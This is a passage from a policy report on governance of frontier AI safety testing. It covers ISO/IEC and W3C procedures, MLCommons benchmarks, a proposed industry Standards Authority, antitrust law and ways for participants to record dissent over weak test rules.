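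Projects at the Linux Foundation usually have a governing board, where the largest funders hold seats, and a separate technical committee of contributors. Non-profits can often join as associates, who have no vote on the board. An evaluator considering joining Appia should therefore ask which committee approves the assessment criteria and whether an associate can sit on it.

Misinterpreting a standard can do as much damage as writing a bad one. In the 1970s, a senior employee of the company that dominated the market for a boiler safety device sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He and the committee's chairman helped produce a letter from the society suggesting that a new rival's device was unsafe, and the company's sales staff used it to win customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme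 Court held the society liable under antitrust law for what its volunteers did in its name, whether or not they meant to benefit it.

MLCommons, the benchmark association with liaison status at SC 42, goes further than Appia by publishing tests itself. Companies, universities and non-profits can join. Its AILuminate benchmark, released in December 2024, covers 12 hazards, including violent crime and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps about half of the 24,000 prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

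Most AILuminate grades depend on how a system compares with a reference built from smaller open models. A system is "Good" if it gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many bad answers as the reference, while "Excellent" requires bad answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts. Suppose the reference gives 120 bad answers to 12,000 hidden prompts. A system that gives 170 is still "Good", even if ten of those answers contain usable instructions for a weapon. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, which makes such a problem easier to spot.

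The AILuminate prompts imitate ordinary users, some of them malicious, in a single exchange. They are a reasonable test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests, but a much weaker test of what an expert attacker could get from the model after a week of trying, or after removing its safeguards.

### Evaluators' own groups

Each evaluator usually negotiates its own access to models. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its safety work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors may see unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on the evaluation. METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.

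OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the programme fell well short of that. Only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of NPR's report, adds that Apollo's assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards yet exist for such evaluations.

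Evaluators could write such a standard together. Transluce and other evaluators launched the AI Evaluator Forum in late 2025, and its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Placing assessors inside a company raises further questions, such as who may read internal messages. Agreeing on the answers would strengthen each evaluator's position, because a developer can otherwise look for an evaluator with lower demands.

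Such a group could still gain work from stricter rules on outside testing, but it is a good place to decide what evidence an assessor needs before vouching for a result, such as the logs of failed runs.

### The plan for a Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator. He wanted the US government to back it and AI companies to pay for it. Independent experts would hold most of the board seats, with industry and government also represented. The tests would apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country, but start-ups and academic systems would be exempt.

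The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI supported Hassabis's idea within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted something stronger. In June he had argued for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models. TechCentral reports that critics at the time worried Hassabis's body would leave Washington with too much control over which models companies could release.

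The Information revealed talks between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

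The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. It would also turn the three companies' existing safety promises into testable criteria, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*. That would make the promises easier to check, but a company that had promised very little could still pass.

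The companies approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, about becoming chief executive. The companies had not said who else could join, who would vote, or what would happen to a member that failed a test.

As of early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. None of the three companies had confirmed a launch, so any claim that it is already operating needs confirmation from one of them. In August, Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work and became chair of Google DeepMind, saying he would spend more time on policy. On 4 December he was at Buckingham Palace to support AI principles presented by King Charles. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

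The three companies had earlier deadlines under the White House accord. They and the other signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the authority opens after that, its first standard may have to compete with rules each company has already written for itself.

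### How far the plan resembles FINRA

FINRA writes and enforces rules for American brokers, watches markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by members' fees, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) notes.

Most of FINRA's power comes from federal law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, so leaving to escape a strict rule means leaving the business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's new rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one brokerage before the SEC could review the decision, partly because of doubts about a private body holding so much power without a government check.

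The planned authority would copy the industry funding and perhaps the rule-writing, but not the legal duty to join or the regulator above it. A company that failed its test could resign and release the model anyway. It might lose customers or face awkward questions in Congress, which could seriously harm a company that depends on selling to banks and governments. But these risks would deter a company in a hurry much less than the threat of losing its licence would.

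Hassabis expected membership to attract companies for another reason. A request to submit a model for testing would show that its developer mattered, which he told Axios was "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". If he is right, companies will want to join, but they will also want a test they can pass.

### Who would run the tests

The three companies were still discussing whether the authority would only write standards or also test models, Prothom Alo reports. People involved in the plan doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the technical ability and money to test the most advanced models.

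Testing would require a lot of computing power. Suppose the authority checks for 50 dangerous behaviours, makes 59 attempts at each, and needs 16 hours per attempt because the tasks are long. That is 2,950 attempts and 47,200 hours of running time. To finish within the 30 days that Hassabis proposed, the authority would have to run at least 66 copies of the model at once. Looking for behaviours that appear in only 1% of attempts would require about five times as many copies. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money to pay for computing and attract good staff.

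If developers ran the tests themselves, the authority would need much less money, but a company could repeat a test and report only its best run. The authority could reduce this risk by requiring complete logs and rerunning some of the tests itself.

The remaining option is certified auditors, who could share the work but would depend on the authority for their certificates and on developers for their fees. An auditor that reported too many failures might find it harder to renew its certificate and to get more work from developers.

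### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez of Cohere calls the large developers' plans a cartel, meaning competitors who agree on terms that suit themselves. His best evidence comes from credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC recognised three agencies whose ratings could be used in its capital rules, but it did not publish criteria that would let others qualify. Bond issuers paid the agencies for their ratings. There were still only three 25 years later, and they went on to give top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

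The SEC did recognise four more agencies over those years, but mergers brought the number back to three. The history is still a useful warning about certifying auditors. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic help to decide who may audit them, an evaluator with a reputation for finding problems could fail to qualify for reasons that look purely technical. Published criteria and a right of appeal to someone outside the industry would make it harder to exclude evaluators in this way.

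Gomez's argument is less persuasive against a published test that anyone can run. A test requiring 59 varied attempts is no weaker because Google helped write it, and Cohere's staff could check the arithmetic themselves.

Hassabis's plan partly answers the charge by exempting start-ups and giving independent experts most of the board seats. But the exemption might create a different problem. If a bank will buy only models that have passed the authority's test, a smaller developer that the authority does not consider important enough to test would save the cost of testing but lose the sale. Letting any developer volunteer for the test at an affordable price would fix this.

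Cohere does not object to common rules in themselves. In November it signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and six governments. The signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

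Some supporters of stronger rules also oppose letting the industry write them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the policy group ARI accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules but wants government to have the final say, because companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not set their own obligations. The law professor Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. The planned authority could satisfy Gadinis if its board were truly independent, but ARI would still want the government to be able to enforce the result.

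### Developers of open models

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can run or modify it. Hassabis proposes testing these models too and giving open-source representatives a place on the board. Developers of open models might still be left outside the authority because of how the tests work.

Suppose two models, one closed and one open, each give dangerous instructions in 5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.1% with them. If the threshold is 1%, the authority could reasonably pass the closed model, because its developer can keep the safeguards running on its own servers, and fail the open one, because users can remove its safeguards.

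That result would not prove bias, but a threshold could still be unfair. If the test compared an open model without safeguards to a closed model with them, even for behaviour that nobody could use to cause serious harm, it would favour the three founders' main business without improving safety. The authority would have to justify the comparison separately for each risk. It should also consider theft, since anyone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards too.

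Several leading developers of open models are Chinese. TechCentral points out that Hassabis did not explain how an American body would get companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu to submit their models for testing. Zhipu's founder argues that security comes from broad access, so he may not want to take part. An authority that tested only willing American companies could miss some of the models most likely to spread beyond anyone's control.

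### What American antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal without examining their effects. They usually judge joint standards under the more flexible rule of reason. Under that rule, the challenger must first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then point to benefits for competition, and the challenger can respond that the companies could have achieved those benefits with less harm.

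A common safety test can benefit competition because it lets buyers compare models. But a shared belief that competition is dangerous is not a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding led to cheap, unsafe structures. A court could likewise reject the defence of developers that agreed to delay their models if they argued only that racing to release them was unsafe.

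Companies can also face antitrust liability for how they win a vote on a standard. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of the National Electrical Code, a widely adopted American code for wiring. They recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic conduit lost by 394 to 390, and a manufacturer of plastic conduit sued. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected the steel companies' argument that their campaign was exempt from antitrust liability because it was like lobbying a legislature. The jury had set the damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples.

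Competitors may jointly ask Congress or a regulator for a testing rule, because antitrust law generally protects real attempts to persuade government. It does not give the same protection to a private body that adopts the rule itself.

Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the government within 90 days of starting its work is liable to a successful challenger only for the challenger's actual losses, not three times that amount. To qualify, the organisation needs an open process, a balance of interests, consensus and a way to appeal. A body in which three developers made all the decisions would struggle to meet those conditions. Even if the planned authority met them, the protection would cover the authority, not Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. The companies might get similar protection for joint research on test methods by registering a research venture.

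Under these rules, some of the authority's possible activities look much safer than others:

| Joint activity | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing how often a dangerous behaviour appears | Low, if companies leave out prices and release plans |
| Publishing a test that anyone may use | Low, if rivals can contribute and the test fits the risk |
| Certifying outside auditors | Moderate, because a rejected auditor could claim unfair exclusion |
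| Agreeing to keep uncertified models off cloud services | High |
| Agreeing to delay releases | High |

Evaluators also compete with one another. They can publish minimum conditions for a sound test, but agreeing to refuse any developer that pays less than a fixed fee would be very risky under antitrust law. In 1990, the Supreme Court ruled against a similar arrangement, in which lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their pay.

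In September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations between competitors. A few days later, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption were seeking barriers to protect them from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI's top lobbyist thought the three companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety. Several antitrust experts agreed that existing law was enough, citing an earlier official statement that companies may share information about cybersecurity.

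Ferguson's suspicion applies more to Amodei's call for a slowdown than to a testing standard. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about an agreement to slow new AI capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. One thought a standards organisation could deal with safety concerns under current law. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

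The founders could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. They would have to describe the authority's membership and voting rules in some detail, and outsiders would benefit if the department published that description. The letter would not address whether the test was strict enough.

### Whether a founder can disown the authority's standard

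If the authority publishes a test that requires one attempt, Google could say, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted 59. An engineer on an ISO working group can say that she lost an argument in a process she did not design. That excuse would be much weaker coming from Google, because it would have helped to create the authority, choose its chief executive and fund it.

Whether a founder can plausibly disown the one-attempt test depends on how the authority votes. If all three founders must agree, none can, because each could have blocked the test. If two can outvote the third, the outvoted founder has a better case, but only if the public knows which company it was. If the authority published a 2–1 result without names, all three could claim that they had objected.

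An independent board would make a founder's disagreement more believable. If the board's experts set the number of attempts and the founders had no vote, Google could criticise the decision much as a broker criticises a FINRA rule. The broker's criticism would still be more believable, because the law obliges it to join, whereas Google would be free to leave. The board's independence would also depend on its funding. If each founder supplied a third of the money and could stop at any time, directors would know that annoying one founder could lose them a third of their budget. Founders could reduce this pressure by committing several years of funding in advance.

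A majority of independent experts may not be enough either. On a hypothetical board of six experts, three founders, one government representative and one open-source representative, the experts could require 59 attempts by a simple majority. If changing a test required two-thirds of the 11 members, the experts would need eight votes, and the founders and one ally could block them.

Founders might also say that the standard is only a minimum, which would be credible if they published and followed stricter tests of their own. But if the authority certified a model under the one-attempt standard and Google advertised the certificate, a buyer could fairly conclude that Google thought the certificate had some value.

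Courts could also hold an authority liable if it certified auditors or tested models, since it would resemble the blood banks' association that the New Jersey judges held liable. It is unsettled whether the authority's founders would share that liability. The principles that Hassabis supported at Buckingham Palace say developers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", which would be awkward to reconcile with blaming a standards body.

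### What observer seats would change

Evaluators could gain a lot from a non-voting seat on the authority, because they could point out flaws in draft tests without voting on rules they might later apply. But the seat would be useful only if it came with access to the test data and the right to speak publicly. An evaluator bound to secrecy might know that a test was weak but be unable to warn buyers, who might be reassured by seeing the evaluator listed on the authority's website.

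A seat would give a rival such as Cohere early warning of expensive requirements and a chance to propose cheaper tests that work equally well. It would not let Cohere stop the founders, so it only partly answers the charge of a cartel. Adding competitors to a meeting also raises the antitrust risk, because more companies could exchange sensitive information. A lawyer, an agenda and proper minutes would help reduce that risk.

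A government observer could compare the authority's results with the government's own tests and ask about any differences. But the observer could not reject a weak rule the way the SEC can reject one from FINRA, and the companies could still present the official's attendance as approval. So a government might prefer to stay out until it had a right to see test results and some power to act on them. Foreign governments have less leverage over American companies and might accept a seat sooner, because an early warning about a dangerous model would be useful to them even without a vote.

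## How to take part while recording disagreement

A participant who thinks a draft is weak can object within the committee, object in public, or leave. At ISO and IEC, most formal objections go into a written record that few people outside the committee see. A developer that wants buyers to know it asked for 59 attempts therefore needs to record its objection in public as well as in the committee.

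| Instrument | Who can use it | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical comment | National bodies and liaison organisations | The committee |
| Negative vote with reasons | National bodies | All national bodies |
| Abstention | National bodies | All national bodies |
| Opposition in the minutes | Anyone taking part in the meeting | The committee or working group |
| Withheld backing | Category A and B liaisons | The committee |
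| Appeal | National bodies | The parent committee, then higher boards |
| W3C formal objection | W3C members and individuals | Usually the public |
| Published dissent | Anyone, within confidentiality rules | The public |
| Withdrawal | Any participant | The committee, and the public if the participant announces it |

### Comments and replacement text

A technical comment is the easiest way to object and has the best chance of changing the text. ISO's comment form has one column for the problem and another for the proposed change. If an objector fills in only the first, the drafters have to find their own solution, and they might settle on five attempts. A better comment would replace "one attempt" with "at least 59 attempts, using varied prompts" and give the chance, under each rule, of missing a behaviour that occurs in 5% of attempts.

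The comment can also propose a fallback in case the committee refuses to require more attempts. The committee could still require testers to report how often a model might misbehave and yet pass. After *n* independent attempts with no bad result, the highest rate of misbehavior that testers cannot rule out at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 95% after one attempt, 26% after ten and just under 5% after 59. A buyer who sees "95%" next to "pass" will probably ask questions about the test, and reporting the figure adds nothing to the cost of testing.

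Under the ISO/IEC Directives, papers are due three weeks before a working-group meeting and six weeks before a committee meeting. The rules discourage delegations from raising substantial comments for the first time at a meeting, because other delegations cannot then consult people in their own countries.

Once the comment period on a committee draft closes, the secretariat has four weeks to circulate all the comments. If it wants to issue a revised draft or move on to the national vote, it must also show how it handled each comment. An objector whose comment was rejected can then challenge that specific decision. The main drawback of commenting is that competitors on the committee will see the evidence, but a developer can report how often a behaviour appeared without disclosing the prompts.

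### Votes, minutes and withheld backing

A negative vote records a whole country's objection, so a company has to persuade its country's mirror committee first. Within 12 weeks of the enquiry vote, the secretariat sends all national bodies the result, with every comment and the response to it. If two P-members object within eight weeks to the chair's decision on what to do next, the committee has to discuss the draft at a meeting. Two countries could therefore force another discussion of the one-attempt clause even after the draft had passed.

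Other countries learn much less from an abstention, because it could mean that the national body had no experts or that its experts disagreed. But the national body can attach comments to an abstention, so a divided mirror committee can still submit its evidence.

Individual experts have no vote, and the minutes are the main record of their objections. The secretary circulates the minutes within four weeks of a meeting, and they count as approved if nobody comments in the following four weeks. An expert whose objection is missing has that time to get it added. Once the minutes are approved, the secretary must destroy any recording or transcript. The safest approach is to read out a short statement at the meeting and give the secretary a written copy.

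An association with liaison status that withholds its backing should explain why in writing, since a committee may otherwise mistake silence for lack of interest. The association may also lose some goodwill by refusing its backing.

### Appeals

Only a national body can appeal, and it must do so within eight weeks of the decision. It must argue that the committee broke the rules, or that the decision is against the interests of trade or of public concerns such as safety. An appeal about a draft must also involve either a question of principle or contents that could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

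An objection that 59 attempts would be better than one may look like an ordinary technical disagreement. The national body would have a stronger case if the committee had not answered its comment, because the Directives require a response to every comment.

A national body's appeal against SC 42, the AI committee, goes first to the parent committee, JTC 1. If JTC 1 supports SC 42, the national body can appeal to the technical management board and then to the governing council, whose decision is final. Work on the standard continues during the appeal, up to and including the final vote. Appeals by four countries delayed publication of Office Open XML but did not prevent it.

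The eight-week deadline for appealing a decision is easy to miss. A meeting's minutes can take four weeks to arrive and another four to become final, and by then the right to appeal may have expired. Decisions circulate within 48 hours, so a company should ask its national body about an appeal as soon as it sees a decision it might want to challenge.

### What participants may publish

A developer cannot simply post the one-attempt draft online and explain what is wrong with it. ISO (2016) set out what people involved in its committees may tell outsiders in a mandatory policy on communication:

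| May share | May not share |
|---|---|
| Which countries belong to a committee | The names of its experts or their employers |
| Whether a ballot passed | How another country voted |
| Committee resolutions | Drafts, minutes and working-group recommendations |
| Their own opinions | Other people's views, or criticism of those views |

The policy may have changed since 2016, so participants should ask their national body for the current version. The 2026 Directives still forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said or contributed in meetings. ISO's code of conduct also covers experts from liaison organisations and applies both during and between meetings, according to ISO's *Guidance and process for addressing misconduct and breaches* (2020).

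These rules allow an expert to object publicly if she labels the objection as her personal opinion and does not speculate about a coming vote. She could write that, in her view, a test for rare dangerous behaviour needs at least 59 varied attempts, but not that the French delegation wants one attempt and will probably win the vote.

ISO also tells experts not to criticise standards from "another ISO committee" or another standards organisation. Read literally, this would let an SC 42 expert criticise SC 42's own published standard but not one from the information security committee. ISO may not have intended this distinction, so an expert who wants to rely on it should first get her national body's interpretation in writing.

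A national body may disclose its own vote but not anyone else's. A company that persuaded its mirror committee to oppose a draft could ask the national body to publish its vote and its reasons. Buyers would then have an official source for the objection.

A developer can best protect itself by publishing its test method before submitting it. The Directives let contributors keep using their original text elsewhere, so the developer could still point to the public version. If the committee then chose to test with a single attempt, readers could compare the standard with the published method without seeing a confidential draft.

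### Formal objections at the W3C

The web standards consortium W3C gives dissent much more publicity. When someone files a formal objection to a decision, W3C staff have 90 days to investigate and mediate. If mediation fails, they write a report setting out both sides, and a council drawn from the staff and two senior boards decides whether to uphold the objection. The council publishes its decision, its reasons and the names of those who took part.

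The consortium's staff must publish every objection to a decision about a public document, even one that the objector has withdrawn. They routinely remove names when the matter is easy to settle, to spare members unhelpful attention. If several members object to the same decision, the staff should publish the objections together so that the press does not single out one member. One published objection to the consortium's vision statement has "Member" in place of the company's name. A developer that wants credit for objecting should therefore publish its objection itself.

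The objector has to make the case. The W3C guidance warns that the council will not do research to support a vague claim such as "this is bad for privacy". By the same standard, an objection that a safety test is "too weak" would probably fail. It would at least get a proper hearing if it gave the test's chance of missing a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time.

Most objections that reach the council fail. W3C lists ten completed cases under the formal process, and the council upheld one objection and overruled at least six. These figures probably understate how useful objections are, because objections that staff settle through mediation never reach the council. The process can also be slow. Staff posted objections to a statement of privacy principles in September 2024, and Le Hégaret (2025) announced in May that the council had overruled them.

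Even an unsuccessful objection can help, because the council may say which concerns still deserve attention. The objection also leaves a public record of the arguments, which an ISO objector has to create separately. A new AI standards authority could adopt the same procedure, ideally before its first dispute.

### Signing part of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Standard's article of the same title quotes xAI as saying it "supports AI safety". xAI complained that other parts of the code and the AI Act would harm innovation, and that the copyright rules went too far.

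Meta declined to sign any part of the EU's AI Code of Practice. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that Meta also thought the code went further than the law. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Neither xAI nor Meta had changed its position by September 2026. At that point, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. According to a note below the list, xAI had signed one chapter and would have to show by other means that it met its transparency and copyright duties.

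The European Commission accepted xAI's partial signature and told readers exactly what it covered, a detail that a list of committee members would not include. But the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reports that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign.

It is not yet clear whether Meta has faced them. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and issue fines on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluation, but the Commission did not name the companies that received it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare how it has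 treated Meta and the signatories.

Neither company was asking for stricter safety tests. A developer that refused to sign because the safety chapter was too weak would be missing from the list just as Meta is, and readers would have to look for its explanation. It would do better to sign the chapter and publish stricter tests of its own.

A company can also use a partial signature to accept more than the law requires. The Act's safety duties apply only to developers whose models pose systemic risk, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers without such models may still sign the safety chapter and specify which models it will cover.

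### Limiting what a standard can be used to claim

Opponents who cannot stop a weak test can ask the committee to publish it as a less binding document, such as a Technical Specification. Turning that document into an international standard later requires approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, followed by the usual national ballots. This gives opponents another chance to change the number of attempts the test requires.

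The ISO/IEC Directives also allow competing Technical Specifications if they do not conflict with an existing international standard. A national body or a category A liaison could propose one that requires 59 attempts, and buyers could choose between the two specifications. The proposer would still need enough countries to support the project and supply experts. Having two specifications might also confuse buyers, and some would choose the cheaper test.

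A developer can limit its own claims without anyone's permission. It can say that it treats the standard as a minimum and publish the stricter test it runs. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI published an account in July 2026 of how its safety work matches the European code. A developer could use a similar document to show where its tests go further than a standard.

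The statement should give the number of attempts, the threshold, who checks the results and what happens if the model fails. Otherwise, a company could say "we go beyond the standard" when it makes two attempts instead of one. The company could also drop the stricter test when it became inconvenient, so a cautious buyer would make the test a requirement of the contract.

### When to leave

National bodies can leave an ISO or IEC committee at any time, and liaison organisations can end their arrangement if talks with the committee fail. A national body that leaves SC 42 loses its vote on Technical Specifications, which include the committee's main testing documents.

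Losing one vote is a poor reason for a developer to leave. A committee can start revising a standard whenever it decides the standard needs changing, and a developer that has left will have less chance to help write the revision. Leaving makes more sense if the body forbids the developer from publishing its own tests, or advertises the developer's name as support for the standard and refuses to correct that impression. It may also be right to leave if the committee has settled the text and has no plans to reopen it, since the developer would then gain little from lending its name.

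A developer should write these conditions down before it joins, so that later frustration doesn't influence them. If it leaves, it should publish its reasons, as EFF and Access Now did. It should also assume that it must still keep any drafts it has seen confidential.

### An invented example: one draft, four seats

Suppose an ISO working group's draft requires one attempt per test, and an industry body plans to use the same rule. In testing, a dangerous behaviour appears in 5% of attempts, so a single attempt would usually miss it. The draft, the participants and the statements below are fictional.

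A company in a mirror committee asks its national body to submit a comment proposing 59 varied attempts instead of one, with the reporting rule as a fallback. If the working group rejects both, the company argues for a negative vote, supplies the technical reasons, and asks the national body to publish its vote. If the working group ignores the comment, the company asks for an appeal within the eight-week limit.

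The company's public statement describes its own practice: "We make at least 59 varied attempts to find each dangerous behaviour. We do not treat one clean attempt as evidence that a model is safe." The statement reveals nothing about the draft or anyone else's position, so the company can publish it before the vote. The company stays on the mirror committee even if it loses the vote, because that committee will decide how the country votes on any revision. The company leaves if the national body tries to stop it from publishing its test method.

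An expert named by a liaison association takes part in a personal capacity because the association has category A status. She sends the working group her replacement text three weeks before it meets. If the working group rejects it, she states her objection at the meeting and checks that it appears in the minutes. She also asks the evaluators in the working group to record their objections, since an objection from a whole interest group is harder to dismiss.

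The association can then withhold its backing and explain the problem to sympathetic national bodies, one of which might vote against the draft or appeal. Once the standard is published, the association says that it did not back the document because one attempt cannot rule out a rare behaviour. The expert can make the same point as a personal opinion. If the association instead backs the one-attempt rule and cites her work as a reason, she resigns and tells the association why in writing.

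An evaluator with no membership can publish its data and a proposed clause, then send both to the working group's convenor and its national body. It can also offer to attend as a guest, but it would then have confidential information to protect. If it stays outside, it can criticise the standard in detail the day it is published.

Organisations that assess conformity to standards may ask an ISO committee to clarify a published document, so the evaluator could ask whether a pass supports a claim that the behaviour never occurs. If the responsible group accepts the question, it has four weeks to respond, and ISO or IEC posts the agreed answer on its website. The answer cannot change the number of attempts, but an official "no" would be useful to buyers.

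The evaluator says publicly, "A model can pass this test and still misbehave often. Our reports state the rate that each result can rule out." It has no seat to give up, but it refuses work from clients who want a report that says only "pass".

A developer that helped found an industry body can propose the 59-attempt rule to the board and ask for a recorded vote. If the proposal fails, the developer can file a formal objection under a procedure like the W3C's. It should have insisted on such a procedure when the founders wrote the body's rules. People who did not take part in the original decision consider the objection, and the body publishes their reasons.

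The founder needs a more specific statement than the other three because outsiders will assume that it approves of a body it created. It could say, "We voted against the one-attempt test. We will run 59 attempts and will not advertise a pass on one." The founder gives the body a fixed deadline, perhaps six months away, to revise the test. If the rule is still in place then, the founder resigns and stops funding the body. It leaves sooner if the body refuses to publish the founder's objection, because staying would make its disagreement hard to believe.
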